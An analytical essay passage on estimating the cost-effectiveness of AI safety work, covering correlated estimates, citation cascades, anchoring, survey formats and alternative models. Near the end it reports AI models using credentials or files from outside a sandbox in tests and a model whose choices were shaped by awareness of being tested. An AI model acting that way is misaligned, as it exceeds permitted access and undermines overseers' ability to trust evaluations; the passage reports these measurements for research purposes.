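Several authors disclose who influenced them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, for example, reports that its writer moved towards Ord's numbers, and Carlsmith thanked several other well-known estimators for comments.

Ord's estimate of a 20% chance of losing control was based partly on how hard safety researchers were finding their work, and Bensinger later surveyed people from the same community. If that community was too pessimistic in those years, Ord's 20% and Bensinger's medians were probably both too high, so Bensinger's medians are only weak confirmation of Ord's estimate.

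The wider survey evidence is more independent. Most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey had no particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so few can have taken their answers from this literature. The superforecasters' risk estimates stayed far below those of the AI experts, so they hadn't simply copied them. A modeller estimating the risk level therefore has perhaps three or four groups whose errors are partly separate: machine-learning researchers, superforecasters, safety specialists and a few individual authors who overlap with the specialists.

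The evidence on responsiveness is much narrower. Wiblin, Zhang, Kiely, NunoSempere, Rethink Priorities and the resilient-food researchers all published in or near effective altruism, and many cite or comment on one another, so a list of ten prices per basis point could easily contain only one or two independent opinions.

### Cascades and citation chains

When Zhang added the September 2022 note, the main worry was that too much later writing, and too many large decisions, would depend on the numbers and cause "information cascades". The term comes from economics, where *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can all copy the same mistake.

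In a simple version of their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue, which is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues. The first person follows their own clue. The second follows theirs if it matches the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two both adopt, the third should adopt even if their own clue points the other way, because two adoptions are stronger evidence than one clue. Everyone after that is in the same position, so they all adopt, and their choices reveal nothing about their clues.

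The crowd settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% error rate of one person acting alone. If eleven people announced their clues and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

Grants resemble this model because outsiders see that a funder approved a grant but seldom see why. Published prices should be safer, because a price can take any value, and someone with a different private view can adjust it slightly instead of having to accept or reject it. But readers can learn from the adjustment only if that person discloses their starting point. Suppose someone privately thinks a basis point costs $3 billion, reads Zhang, and then publishes $1 billion. Their estimate appears to confirm the top of Zhang's range, even though their own evidence pointed well above it.

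Cascades in the model are fragile because everybody knows that they rest on little information, so one good piece of public evidence can reverse them. Likewise, a single careful estimate of what a set of safety grants achieved, with its working shown, should outweigh a long list of bars.

Citations can make a claim look better supported than it is, even in a field with laboratory data. In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority*, Steven Greenberg (2009) studied the claim that, in people with a certain muscle disease, the muscles produce a protein called beta-amyloid, which then injures them. He mapped 242 papers that dealt with the claim and the 675 citations between them. Authors mostly ignored the papers whose data weakened the claim. Many papers repeated it without adding data, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in successful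 applications for research funding.

Estimates of AI safety's cost-effectiveness spread in a similar way, with many documents repeating a number and few adding evidence for it. The commenter on the 2022 post worried about long citation trails that end in an extremely rough guess, and suggested that people redo such analyses before citing them. The post's author agreed, and said that bolding the word "rough" in the table's heading probably hadn't been enough.

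Unlike in Greenberg's case, writers in this field usually link to their sources and admit their doubts, so a patient reader can often trace a number to its origin in an hour. But Greenberg could compare the claim with experiments that contradicted it. Nobody has run an experiment that would contradict $100 million per basis point, so a mistaken price can stay in use for years even when everybody can see where it came from.

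### When agreement and deference are reasonable

Estimates that share a source can still be accurate. Ten doctors who have read the same large trial will give similar advice, and it will probably be good, though their agreement adds little evidence beyond the trial itself. The formula for effective estimates depends on the correlation between people's errors, but a good shared source makes those errors small. In AI safety, the shared source for responsiveness is usually somebody's guess, and estimates that rely on it repeat any error it contains.

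Deferring can also be rational. Zhang worried about a cascade but still thought that people with limited time could reasonably base decisions roughly on the 2021 numbers. A grantmaker with an hour for an application will rarely improve on a figure that someone else spent days on.

Modellers who each improve their own estimate by drawing on the same expert can make the average of their estimates less accurate. Suppose ten modellers and one expert each make an independent guess of equal quality, and each modeller then publishes the average of their own guess and the expert's. This halves the variance of each modeller's error. But the expert's error is now in every published figure, so the average of the ten is only as accurate as the average of about 3.6 independent guesses. If the modellers also published their original guesses, a reader could average all eleven independent guesses.

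## Anchoring: how a number already seen shapes the next one

Estimates can also resemble one another when nobody has copied anything. Anchoring is the tendency for a number someone has already seen to pull their later judgements toward it. A modeller might read Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point, reject it as a gut feeling, work out a new estimate from scratch, and still end up closer to $100 million than if they had never seen it. Because the new estimate wouldn't need to cite Zhang's, a reader who checked the references would count the two as independent.

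Moving towards somebody else's number is often reasonable, as when *Some thoughts* deliberately defers in part to Ord. Anchoring is any movement beyond what the evidence behind the earlier number justifies, so the cleanest experiments use numbers that provide no evidence.

### The wheel experiment and later tests

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the best-known anchoring experiment. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. The participant said whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the share. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

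Psychologists often measure anchoring by dividing the gap between the two groups' answers by the gap between the two anchors. For the wheel, that is 20 ÷ 55, or 36%. A result of 0% would mean that people ignored the anchor, and 100% would mean that their answers moved as far as the anchor did.

Expertise doesn't seem to give much protection against anchoring. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents in Tucson tour a house and value it. Agents who read a listing price of $65,900 valued it at about $68,000 on average, and those who read $83,900 valued it at about $75,000. The gap between the valuations was 41% of the gap between the listing prices, compared with 48% for business students. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and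 Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled three chose about five.

These were small studies, but a large replication found the same basic effect. The Many Labs project (2014) repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and its four anchoring questions produced some of its largest effects, bigger than in the original research. But its anchors carried some information. For example, participants learned either that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York or that it is less than 6,000 miles away. The evidence for irrelevant anchors is less consistent. When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated a well-known experiment on whether arbitrary numbers change what people will pay, they found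 a much weaker effect.

A default in a published AI safety tool is closer to a listing price than to a number on a wheel, because users have some reason to think it is informative. Suppose one group of modellers saw a default of 0.1% for the relative reduction in risk from spending $1 billion, and another saw 10%. If the anchoring index were again 36%, but on a logarithmic scale, the two groups' own estimates would differ by a factor of about five. But no study has measured anchoring in AI safety cost-effectiveness models, so the true index could be much lower or higher.

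### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger shift when it changed how it asked the public about extinction. Alongside its 2022 tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a summary Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. They answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

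The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using another method. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the risk by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

| Median answer for 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after the examples | First answer ÷ second |
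|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

This choice of risk level matters more than any other in this literature. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, saving one present life costs $625 when the risk is 2% and $375 million when it is 1 in 30 million.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from the format. Being asked again may also have led people to think their first answers were wrong. To separate the causes, researchers would need to randomly assign people to percentages or odds, and to rare or common examples. One commenter proposed a similar test, in which some people would see the lightning and president examples as percentages and others would see odds with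 nothing rarer than a fatal car accident, at 1 in 100.

### Which format is distorted?

Answering in percentages may push estimates up. In everyday life people mostly see percentages between about 5% and 95%, so someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% or 2% without meaning one in a hundred. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI. When asked whether the risk was therefore zero, she put it at around 15%.

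People also read the formats differently. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that a percentage generally seems less risky than the same probability given as a frequency, such as 5 in every 100. Someone with a given level of worry might therefore choose a higher number when answering in percentages. That would explain a modest gap between formats, but hardly a factor of 600,000.

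The odds version has problems too, because examples as rare as 1 in 10 million may act as anchors. The institute found signs of this when it removed the lowest examples. Several people then chose the lowest probability still on the list, so their answers depended on which examples they saw. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated, or may have been trying to say that the risk was very low.

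The "1 in X" format can also confuse people about which way the scale runs. The same guide to communicating statistics warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger chance than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Anyone who made that mistake would have typed a larger X to express more concern, which would have lowered the median probability.

1 in 15 million is very hard to defend as an estimate of the total risk. In his book, Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets alone at about one in a million over the next century, 15 times as high, based on astronomers' counts of objects in space. Hadshar lists the superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes by 2100 as 0.0043%, about 650 times the public's figure for all causes, though the superforecasters may have overestimated small risks too.

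A third question format produced a different answer. According to Williams, the college graduates' median prediction for the year of human extinction was 2500. If that meant even odds of extinction by then, with the same danger every year, the risk by 2100 would be about 11%. But their median estimate of the number of people still to be born was 9 billion, whereas current birth rates would produce about 60 billion by 2500. A commenter suspected that many respondents had imagined one extinction scenario and guessed its date. The public's answers are too inconsistent to use as a risk estimate, whatever the question format.

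Modellers rarely use the public's numbers, so it matters more whether experts and superforecasters would shift as well. As of September 2024, Karger's team hadn't tried the odds version on either group. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement of the results, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among tournament participants. Most of the experts already had views about the risks, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

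Both reasons are sensible, but "smaller" doesn't specify by how much. A commenter imagined superforecasters' estimates dropping by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000. Their median probabilities of AI extinction would then be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000 respectively, making the experts the less worried group. Technical training doesn't guarantee accuracy with small probabilities. When Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta (1948) had people bid for gambles, professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overvalued long shots, as students did.

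The result also weakens Grace's defence of the 5% median in AI Impacts' surveys, that somebody who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%. The typical member of the public wrote 2% under one method and 1 in 30 million under the other. Published AI researchers may be more careful, but nobody has shown that they are, and a randomised odds question in the next survey would be an easy way to find out.

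### Defaults and other people's forecasts

Some users leave a model's pre-filled value unchanged, so their results depend on the default. Others replace it but choose a number too close to it. The default's influence on the second group is harder to spot, because the software records their number as a deliberate choice.

One user of Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool doubted their intuition about the AI megaproject after seeing the tool's much lower figure, which may have been close to anchoring. Doubting an intuition is fair when the figure is good evidence, but this one came mostly from a default that the team had told people not to trust.

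Impact List, a website that ranks philanthropists, offers a few alternative worldviews, but *Introducing Impact List* describes them as simple tweaks to the defaults. A user who switches between them therefore still sees variations on one set of numbers. The site's creator hopes to add worldviews from well-known researchers and organisations, which would give users several starting points, provided the contributors choose their values before seeing the site's defaults.

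The wording of a question can also give forecasters an anchor. One tournament question asked what share of Americans would call themselves very or fairly happy in future polls, and listed past results, most recently 86% in 2019. Williams reports that the median forecasts for 2100 were 87% among superforecasters and 85% among experts. Polls of happiness change slowly, so staying close to the last result may be good forecasting, but anchoring would have produced the same answers. Quoting an earlier estimate in a question about responsiveness would be worse, because that estimate wouldn't come from a series of real measurements.

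Seeing other people's answers can have a similar effect. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, and let some of them see the others' estimates between rounds. The estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group's average got no more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is a counterexample. Participants saw one another's forecasts for months and earned money for predicting them, yet Karger and colleagues found that neither side changed the other's forecasts much. People with firm opinions about extinction evidently don't adjust them towards every number they see. Far fewer people have firm opinions about how much $1 billion would reduce the risk, so anchoring is probably a bigger problem for estimates of that reduction than for estimates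 of the risk itself.

### Language models as estimators

Impact List's estimate for ALLFED, the resilient-food group, shows what an anchored estimate from a language model might look like. The model started from a Rethink Priorities researcher's estimate of $260 million per basis point and made two adjustments that together raised the cost sixfold. The published assumptions use the word "anchor" for the intermediate figure.

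The researcher, Marie Buhl, called the estimate "extremely rough" in *Speedrun*. If the model had started at the bottom of Buhl's confidence interval, $2.2 million, and made the same two adjustments, it would have reached $13 million per basis point instead of $1.6 billion. Starting at the top, $2.7 billion, would have given $16 billion. The starting point therefore affected the result much more than the model's adjustments for the differences between Buhl's project and an ordinary donation.

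The site's analysis of ALLFED's benefits this century followed the same pattern, starting from a charity evaluator's estimate of about $170 per life for policy work and adjusting it upwards. Starting from a published figure is normal practice, and neither case proves that the model was anchored in the psychologists' sense. The creator could test for anchoring by running the same prompts with a different starting estimate, or with none, and comparing the results.

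Experiments on language models give good reason to run that test. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how numbers in a prompt changed the probabilities that six open-source models gave to possible answers. The answers mostly shifted towards the anchor, though the size of the shift varied widely between models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compared ways of reducing the effect. None removed it, but letting the model reason before answering helped most. Leading models now routinely do this, so they may be less susceptible than many of those in the 2025 tests.

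*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises research suggesting that a model's resistance to anchoring depends more on its confidence than on its accuracy. Models could resist an anchor when they were confident in a wrong answer, but remained susceptible when they had little confidence in a right one. If this carries over to cost-effectiveness estimates, a language model should be easiest to anchor on questions like responsiveness, where it has no solid facts to rely on.

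Changing the prompt is unlikely to be enough to prevent anchoring. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tried dozens of prompts, including one designed to counter anchoring, and found that small changes in wording rarely made forecasts more accurate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking a model for several estimates doesn't reliably remove bias either. None of these papers tested estimates of what AI safety work achieves.

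### Ways to reduce anchoring

The simplest precaution is to collect private estimates first. Before opening a tool or reading earlier models, each person writes down a number, a range and a short explanation, and the organiser keeps these answers even if people later revise them. The tournament's first stage worked this way. Lorenz and colleagues' results support this precaution, since their students' estimates became much less diverse once the students could see one another's answers.

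Numbers people saw earlier can still influence their private answers. Most specialists already know Ord's estimate of one in ten, and people also anchor on their own earlier work, as Carlsmith recognised when his three-premise version gave the same 5% as his original six-premise version. An organiser can ask people which estimates they remember, and recruit some who know the technology but haven't read the cost-effectiveness literature.

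Before settling on a number, each person can also list reasons why the figure they have in mind might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers, who valued an old car after hearing a high or a low suggestion. The suggestion shifted their valuations by about 1,000 marks, but by only about 350 marks when the experimenters first asked for arguments against it. A modeller looking at a default of 1% per $1 billion could likewise write down why the true figure might be 0.01%.

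A group can then revise its answers in Delphi-style rounds. The organiser circulates people's reasons as well as their numbers, and repeats this until the answers stop changing much. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Discussion may also help. *Research Summary*, which covers earlier forecasting tournaments, reports that teams did better on a question when more of their members engaged with it, up to about 50 to 60% of the team. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because people choose to discuss the questions they understand best.

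Most Delphi research used questions with checkable answers. The first-round summary may itself become an anchor, though circulating the reasons before the numbers might limit this. For a quantity like responsiveness, the organiser should also publish the first-round answers, because nobody can tell from the final ones whether people agreed with the arguments or drifted towards the median.

Randomising the format would show how much the answers depend on it. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) offer a model in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. In a series of surveys, their 1,147 participants each answered two sets of forecasting questions twice, in a different format each time, with the order of the question sets assigned at random. A survey of AI researchers could use percentages first for half of them and odds first for the other half.

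Randomising only measures a distortion, and averaging won't remove a distortion as large as the one the institute found. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is 1%, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 39,000, so the modeller still needs a reason to trust one format more than the other.

Questions with known answers could show whether seeing another number makes guesses more accurate. Karger asked interviewer Luisa Rodriguez to guess the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she said it was below one in a million. After hearing that the chance of death by lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so here the extra number helped. One guess is weak evidence, but the institute has begun a larger experiment on rare events, led by Pavel Atanasov. Among the first few hundred people, some question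 formats produced more accurate answers than others. Researchers would still have to assume that a format that works for bee stings also works for AI, because there is no record of AI-caused extinctions to check answers against.

Interactive tools can get the equivalent of a private first estimate by leaving the input box blank and showing their own value and its source only after the user enters one. Nobody has tested whether this improves AI safety estimates. Blank boxes would put some people off, and others would search for a number and probably enter Ord's 10% or a survey median. A tool with enough users could instead assign them different starting values at random and record their final answers. If people who started at 0.1% and people who started at 10% gave similar final answers, anchoring would be a minor problem for that tool. If their answers differed, the gap would be the first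 direct measurement of anchoring in an AI safety model.

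## Models that avoid a single borrowed number

A modeller who doesn't trust any published figure for responsiveness can try to do without one. They can run the model over every value that seems possible, or calculate how well a grant would have to work to beat the alternative. They can also count something easier to observe than risk, or compare safety projects only with each other.

### Running the model over a range

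Jones took the first approach in his paper on how much society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. People in his model divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time extinction risk that arrives after about ten years. They care only about their own remaining lives, so the main results give no weight to future generations. For each uncertain input, Jones chose a range and treated every value in it as equally likely.

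| Input | Baseline | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% | Set cautiously, against a 0.3% death rate from Covid-19 and survey medians of 5 to 10% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% | Assumed |
| Share of that removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% | Assumed |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | Figures that American agencies use |
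| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | Judgement, from the recent pace of AI |

The second and third rows determine responsiveness, and neither has a source. Jones let them vary almost as widely as they can.

He then solved the model 10 million times with values drawn from these ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and spending nothing was best in only 13% of runs. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give the exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

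Spending nothing is best, according to Jones, when

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, ξ = 0.5, T = 10 and W = 0.6. Their product is 3, so some spending is worthwhile.

This condition appears to contain a mistake, because it counts the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that in the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per American. The recommended policy, 15.8% of GDP for ten years, would cost each person about $134,000 for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000.

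Counting all ten years of the cost removes T from the condition, so the baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3 and the best policy is to spend nothing. Spending nothing is best in around four-fifths of simulations, up from a third. Jones's rough lower bound also falls, from 1.8% of consumption to about 0.2% a year for a decade.

His broader conclusion may still be right. With his other baseline values, some spending is worthwhile if the risk is above roughly 2.4%. At 5%, the median in AI Impacts' surveys, the best policy is to spend about 8% of GDP a year for a decade. Giving weight to future generations would also raise the best level of spending. But the case for large spending then depends on the risk level or on concern for future people, and a selfish public facing a 1% risk would spend nothing.

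The choice of distribution also matters. At a 5% risk, spending is worthwhile only if a year's GDP would remove more than about 28% of the removable risk. On Jones's range, where every value from 0 to 99% is equally likely, the chance of that is 71%. If each order of magnitude between 0.1% and 99% were equally likely instead, the chance would be 18%. A modeller who uses a range avoids borrowing a single value for responsiveness, but still has to decide how to spread the probability, and has no more evidence for that decision than for a single value.

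*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a method that needs no probabilities for how well safety research works. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among building stronger models, safety research and serving customers, and a regulator sets the shares before anyone knows how well the research works. Gan picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a rule does than the best rule chosen with full knowledge. Among the possibilities Gan tested, committing early loses little unless safety research also speeds up the development of stronger models.

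Some of Gan's conclusions don't depend on the risk level either. The model includes a threshold that determines whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research on stronger models. That threshold is the same whether the risk without extra safety work is 75% or 25%. The benefit does vary with the risk level, as the same policy lowers a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%. Gan describes these results as a scenario built on judgements about risk. The method can only protect against possibilities that the modeller thought to include.

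### Working backwards from a decision

Jones's condition for spending nothing is a break-even test for a whole country. A funder can test a single grant in a similar way, by finding the smallest effect that would make the grant better than a stated alternative and then judging whether that effect is plausible.

Suppose a funder has $10 million and could save lives through health charities for $5,000 each, roughly the figure that NunoSempere uses. The health charities would save 2,000 people. With eight billion people alive, an AI safety grant saves as many in expectation if it lowers the chance of extinction by

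2,000 ÷ 8 billion = 0.00000025

or a quarter of a microprobability. Calculating this takes no estimate of how dangerous AI is or how well safety work succeeds. The risk level comes back when the funder asks whether the figure is plausible, because a reduction can't be larger than the risk. The table treats every AI catastrophe as killing everyone, and the last column assumes that money keeps working at the same rate.

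| Risk level | Whose estimate | Share of the risk that $10 million must remove | Share that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Concerned group, 2023 | 0.0001% | 0.013% |
| 10% | Ord | 0.00025% | 0.025% |
| 3% | AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.0008% | 0.08% |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.007% | 0.66% |
| 0.12% | Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.02% | 2.1% |

Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk passes the test in every row except the last. At Ord's risk level of 10%, the assumed reduction is forty times what the test requires, so a funder who accepts that risk level could think Greaves and MacAskill far too optimistic and still prefer the safety grant.

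Few people have any feeling for 0.00025%, so it helps to break the figure up. Suppose the grant has a 1% chance of leading AI companies to adopt a new safety method they would otherwise have ignored. At a 10% risk, the method would have to remove at least 0.025% of the risk for the grant to break even. Someone who knows the method may have a view on whether it could.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, offers another check. The experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from misaligned AI by 2030 at 17% under business as usual, and at 9% if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. This comes closer to measuring how risk responds to safety work than anything in the AI Impacts surveys or the forecasting tournaments, because the same people estimated the risk at two levels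 of that work.

It still can't supply a cost per basis point, because the scenarios have no budget. At the health charities' rate, a fall of eight percentage points would be worth $3.2 trillion if every such catastrophe killed everyone, but $32 billion if each killed one person in a hundred. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also warns that the gap between the scenarios could reflect how tractable the experts thought a risk was or how severe they thought it was to begin with.

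The effect the grant needs to have depends on the alternative it is compared with. To match another safety project at Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point, the grant would have to reduce risk by ten microprobabilities, forty times the reduction it needs to match the health charities. That price is a guess, so the test is most useful when there is solid evidence for the alternative. The funder also has to subtract any harm the project might do.

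### Counting research years

Some evaluators measure an output that comes well before any change in risk. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into the field. The models count quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. They start from the time somebody spends on research and multiply it by several weights:

- how much an hour of this type of researcher's work is worth compared with a research scientist's
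- how able the researcher is
- how relevant the topic is compared with adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them
- how soon the work happens, with each year of delay reducing its value by 20%.

Suppose a programme leads a student to spend a year on safety research three years from now. An hour of the student's work is worth half an hour of a scientist's, the student has ordinary ability, and the topic is twice as relevant as adversarial robustness. (These weights are invented.) With a factor of 0.8 for each year of delay, the programme produces 0.5 × 1 × 2 × 0.8³, or about 0.5 QARYs. Only research that wouldn't have happened without the programme counts.

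The results include 4.7 QARYs per $1 million for Atlas, a fellowship for school students, and 29,000 for a social event at the NeurIPS conference. The Center for AI Safety prefers QARYs to basis points because people can fairly soon check parts of a QARY estimate, such as how many researchers a programme reached and what they went on to study.

These models still depend heavily on judgement, as the discount rate shows. They discount future research by 20% a year, so a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a student now partway through university would finish a doctorate. If research instead became 20% more valuable with each year of delay, because better AI models would be available to study, a year of research today would be worth only 0.23 years of research done eight years from now. Switching from the first assumption to the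 second would make that student's future research about 26 times as valuable relative to research today.

A funder who wants to compare these programmes with health charities also needs to know how much a research year lowers the risk. The table applies the break-even test, again at $5,000 per life.

| Programme | Cost per QARY | Lives each QARY must save | Required fall in extinction risk per QARY |
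|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | $210,000 | 43 | 1 in 190 million |
| Student group | $7,100 | 1.4 | 1 in 5.6 billion |
| NeurIPS workshop | $300 | 0.06 | 1 in 130 billion |
| NeurIPS social event | $35 | 0.007 | 1 in 1.2 trillion |

The last column also measures responsiveness, but per year of research instead of per dollar. The Center for AI Safety says that converting QARYs to basis points would require strong assumptions. It adds that the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders has no value in QARYs, so a funder choosing between research and policy would need a way to convert between the two. NunoSempere makes the same point about intermediate units in general, that comparing one with another requires judging their relative value or estimating how much each reduces risk.

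Even within research, the relevance weight includes a small judgement about responsiveness. An evaluator who counts an hour on one topic as worth two on another judges that an hour on the first will do twice as much to make AI safe.

### Comparing projects with each other

A funder who has set aside money for AI safety only needs to know which projects are better. NunoSempere describes asking several people how much they value each project relative to the others, then using their answers to place all the projects on one scale.

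For example, suppose an evaluator thinks grant B would do three times as much good as grant A, and grant C five times as much as B. These answers imply that C would do 15 times as much good as A, but when asked directly, the evaluator says eight. Such inconsistencies are useful because they prompt people to think again. If the evaluator stands by all three answers, taking geometric means is one way to reconcile them, and it gives A, B and C values of 1, 2.4 and 9.9. If A costs $1 million, B $2 million and C $3 million, then B does 1.2 times as much good per dollar as A, and C does 3.3 times as much, so the funder should start with C.

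Nobody in this example had to state a risk level or a price per basis point. As with shared defaults, an exaggerated view of the danger from AI wouldn't change how the grants rank. But the scale can't show whether C is worth funding, since the best of three useless grants would still come first. Ratios also can't describe a grant that does harm. To choose between C and a health charity, the funder would need to know how many lives C is worth.

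People may also disagree about the ratios because they see the whole problem differently. Someone who expects powerful AI within three years may rank a policy campaign above a doctoral programme, while someone who expects it in thirty may rank them the other way round. In the discussion under *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?*, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda suggested grouping worldviews and estimating what an extra $1 million would achieve under each. Averaging the ratios across the groups would hide the disagreement.

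NunoSempere considers relative values feasible but only "maybe" recommends them, because collecting them takes a lot of time and the results are hard for outsiders to interpret. He gives the same "maybe" to direct estimates of how much a project reduces existential risk. He fully recommends two of the ten strategies he reviews: estimating intermediate outputs, and simple checks such as whether an organisation is doing anything or is absurdly expensive for what it does. He would use expert intuition in moderation and mostly avoid using other funders as a benchmark. He rejects scoring projects on a checklist, because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as valuable.

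He also thinks natural experiments are unlikely to be available, but one of his suggestions would help the models that count research years. An evaluator could compare the later research of people who narrowly won a fellowship place with that of people who narrowly missed one. The difference would be evidence of the fellowship's effect, which those models otherwise have to estimate. Fellowships are small, so the evaluator would probably have to combine several years of applicants.

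### Could measured behaviour replace opinion?

AI companies publish many measurements of how their models behave, which might seem a better basis for estimates than intuition. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports one of the clearest improvements. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

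No published cost-effectiveness model of AI safety work appears to use results like these as an input. To do so, a modeller would need a rule that connects the test rate to the risk of catastrophe. One possible rule is

new risk = old risk × (new rate ÷ old rate)^k

where k is how closely the risk follows the test rate. With an old risk of 10%, the improvement from 39% to 3.1% would have very different effects depending on k.

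| k | New risk | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 7.8% | 22% |
| 0 | 10% | 0% |

The test doesn't provide a value for k. The rate per scenario depends on which scenarios the testers chose, and a model in everyday use encounters far more situations than a test can contain. Even at 3.1%, a model would have about a 96% chance of breaking the rules at least once in 100 independent scenarios of this kind. Almost all such incidents would fall far short of a catastrophe, which would also require a model capable of enormous damage and people who failed to stop it.

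Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In a separate set of automated audits, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The rate outside tests could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one.

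Anthropic bases its own assessments on measurements but states the verdict in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes a chain of claims, for example that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and that some kinds of harm are "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. In November, after the sandbox results had improved more than twelvefold since Mythos 5, Pogorelec reported that the rating for Mythos 5.2 was still low. A modeller would have to decide what probability "low" means and whether that probability changed between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

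Researchers have tried to estimate narrower risks from benchmark scores. The pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked experts to translate scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, into the probability that somebody succeeds in creating malware. They estimated 30 to 35% with the language models of the time, and 40 to 65% with models that had mastered the test. These probabilities are still expert judgements, even though they are based on measured scores. Malware is a favourable case because people can eventually compare the estimates with real attacks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, found that the field had overlooked established methods for modelling risk, and worked through examples of translating scores into risk in deployment.

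Estimating responsiveness also requires knowing what caused an improvement and what it cost. Mythos 5.2 differs from Mythos 5 in many ways, and the two test rates don't show how much of the change came from safety research, let alone from research that a donor paid for.

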